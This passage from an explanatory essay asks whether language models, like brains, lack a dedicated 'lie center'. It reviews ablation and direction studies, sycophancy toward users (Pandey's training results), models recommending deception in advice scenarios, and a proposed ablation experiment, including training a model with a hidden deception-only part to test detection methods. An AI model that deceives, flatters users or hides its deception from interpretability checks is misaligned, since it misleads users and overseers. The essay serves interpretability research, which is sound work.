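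The strongest evidence for separate abilities comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Instead of choosing the most active neurons, they estimated how much each one affected the answer. Every question had an altered version with a different correct answer, and a neuron's score was

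importance = (activity on original − activity on altered version) × (effect on the answer per unit of activity)

If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the altered version, and each unit of activity raises the score of the right answer by 0.2, its importance is 0.4. A very active neuron has an importance of zero if its activity is the same on both versions.

When the researchers disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. Social reasoning was the least distinct, with accuracy falling by 7.9% on other social tasks. GPT-2, an old model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the finer divisions.

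Han and colleagues compare this specialization to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. A model saves no energy by using fewer neurons, so specialization can evidently arise without the brain's need to save energy. Still, the models learned from text that people wrote, so their specialization arose less independently than the bat's wings did.

The results of Han and colleagues are compatible with those of Sahin and colleagues. Only two of the nine kinds of social task were about beliefs and goals, and the two groups studied different components. A model could use general attention heads to detect that a belief is out of date and separate neurons for information about people.

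A small part of a language model can affect mentalizing without being a mentalizing center. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that disturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters changed its performance on mentalizing tasks. It did so by affecting how the model represents the positions of words, which many other tasks also require. Similarly, a search for the parts involved in lying might find a tiny part that matters only because the model needs it to follow a complicated situation.

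Given these studies, removing a model's capacity for mentalizing to stop it from deceiving would probably harm its other abilities too. For example, a model that could no longer tell what a user believes would be bad at explaining things to that user. But none of these studies tested whether deception also involves a component specific to it.

### Where the comparison fails

fMRI blurs together many neurons and several seconds of activity. In a language model, researchers can record every unit at every token and follow information from one part to another. The failure to find a lie center in scans is therefore weak evidence about what a search inside a model would find. Full access doesn't guarantee understanding, however. Jamaa and colleagues could read every unit they tested, and they still selected ones that made no special difference.

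Researchers can switch off one part of a language model, ask it a thousand questions, then restore that part and switch off another, whereas they can't choose or undo the damage from a stroke. They can also compare the altered model with an intact copy. Han and colleagues tested 2,070 combinations of tasks in this way, which would be impossible with patients. One problem with this method, called ablation, is that other parts of the model can make up for the missing one, as Pandey suspects happened in the largest models. Another is that setting an attention head to zero can give the rest of the network an input it never normally receives.

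Brain areas have a fairly stable anatomy, whereas a language model may carry a trait as a direction, a pattern across many units that also do other work. Two behaviors can use many of the same parts and still be separable, as Pandey found by studying agreement with users' opinions on contested questions, which have no factual answer. Many of the attention heads that mattered for this also mattered for sycophancy about facts, but the direction for agreeing with opinions was almost at a right angle to the one for factual correctness (cosine between −0.14 and 0.14).

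However, there may not be a single direction to remove. Ying and colleagues isolated some directions common to all the kinds of truth they studied, some shared by only a few kinds, and some specific to one. Brains may well use directions too, as Lee and colleagues assumed when they corrected their decoder. In practice, though, researchers can subtract a direction from a working model but not from a working brain.

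People often tell the truth by default and need effort to lie, though the cheating experiments suggest that some people cheat by default. Language models may work differently. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models for advice in situations where honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. When the models had to answer immediately, they favored honesty about 80% of the time.

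That looks like a truthful default, but the models became more honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. If the models needed effort to overcome a truthful default, more reasoning should have made lying easier. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with people, who in some experiments become less honest when given time to deliberate. However, the human evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the models only recommended deception and did not deceive anyone themselves.

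In the same study, rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding random noise to the model's activity changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. If almost any disturbance makes a model more honest, then when researchers look for lying by ablating some heads, a fall in deception may have nothing to do with what those heads normally do.

Developers can also train a model so that its functions are easier to separate, which nobody can do with a brain. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose training included a spatial objective and which developed clusters of units for language, for demanding problems and, more weakly, for mentalizing. Such clusters don't show that one could remove a function without damaging others. But Han and colleagues cite a model with specialized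 subnetworks that kept its reasoning performance and became easier to steer. Future training might separate deception from other abilities, even if the two are inseparable in every brain and every current model.

### Ability and inclination

The argument from brains does not distinguish the ability to deceive from the inclination to do it. A burglar and a locksmith may have the same skills and differ only in how they choose to use them, so looking for a skill that only the burglar has would not reveal the difference.

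Most of the evidence that lying uses general functions concerns the ability to lie. It includes pooled brain scans of people instructed to lie, the extra time that lies take, and the trouble Parkinson's patients had when asked to lie about photographs. These findings suggest that destroying the ability to lie would probably destroy other abilities as well.

By contrast, people's inclination to lie can change a good deal without broad damage to other functions, if two findings hold up. Patients with damage to the DLPFC lied more for money without becoming less generous in general, and a weak current over the right DLPFC reduced cheating without detectably changing other financial choices. The evidence is limited, since neither study measured how well people could lie on request.

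The distinction between the ability to lie and the inclination to lie matters just as much for language models. The attention heads that researchers find by telling a model to lie are evidence about its ability to lie, or perhaps only about its ability to follow the instruction. The situations that Merrill and Srivastava designed come closer to measuring inclination, because the models could have been honest.

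Pandey also trained two models to agree less with users' mistakes. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. Decoders trained on sycophancy still distinguished true statements from false ones about as well as before, so the training changed the models' behavior but left a signal of the truth in place. That may be the better outcome for a developer, because a model with no representation of lies could hardly write a convincing swindler or warn a user about a scam.

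### An experiment that could decide

To test whether language models have a part dedicated to deception, researchers would need a model that tells several kinds of chosen lies, such as overselling a product for a commission, denying a mistake to avoid blame, praising a bad poem or protecting a third person. Some situations should also allow it to mislead with a true statement, because a part used only for false statements would not serve deception in general. For every deceptive answer, the researchers should confirm that the model gives the true answer when it has no incentive to deceive. They should also ask it to predict what the listener will believe, as Volz and colleagues did with people.

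Each situation would need matched versions without deception. In one, the model could get the same payoff by stating a preference, as in the control game Lee and colleagues used. In another, the model and the user would agree beforehand that "yes" means "no", so the model has to reverse its answer without fooling anyone. In a third, the model would correct the user's false belief, which takes mentalizing but is honest.

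The researchers would search for heads, neurons and directions using some kinds of lie and then switch them off during the others. Merrill and Srivastava's transfer test was similar but had no matched controls. A simple measure of the result would be

selectivity = (fall in the kinds of lie not used in the search) − (largest fall in any matched control)

Suppose ablation reduces lying from 40% of opportunities to 10%, a fall of 30 percentage points. If the largest fall in any control is 4 points, selectivity is 26 points. If selfish choices without a lie instead fall by 28 points, selectivity is only 2 points, and the ablation has mostly made the model less selfish.

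The two sides should expect different results:

| What researchers measure after ablation | If deception uses only general functions | If deception has a part of its own |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of chosen lies | Fall only along with a control | Fall sharply |
| Selfish choices without a lie | Fall if the part serves valuation | Little change |
| Agreed reversals and correcting false beliefs | Worse if the part serves control or mentalizing | Little change |
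| Lies told on instruction | Worse if the part serves the ability to lie | Worse for a part serving ability, little change for one serving inclination |
| Knowledge, reasoning and fiction | Some of them worse | Little change |

The fiction test matters because a story can contain false sentences without deceiving the reader. Researchers would also have to let the model write freely after the ablation. Random ablations that disturb the model's activity just as strongly would show how much of any gain in honesty comes from the disturbance alone.

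Both sides could also be partly wrong. Ablating one set of attention heads might stop sales lies but not flattery, and ablating another set might do the reverse, with neither affecting any of the controls. The model would then have specialized parts for different kinds of deception but no single center, and developers would have to remove each kind separately.

If a search for a lie center in a language model found nothing, researchers would still need to check whether their method could have found one. They could train a second model in which one removable part is active only during deception, then have people who don't know where that part is run the same search. They should repeat the test with the part spread across many units as a direction, because a method that finds a compact group of attention heads might miss it.
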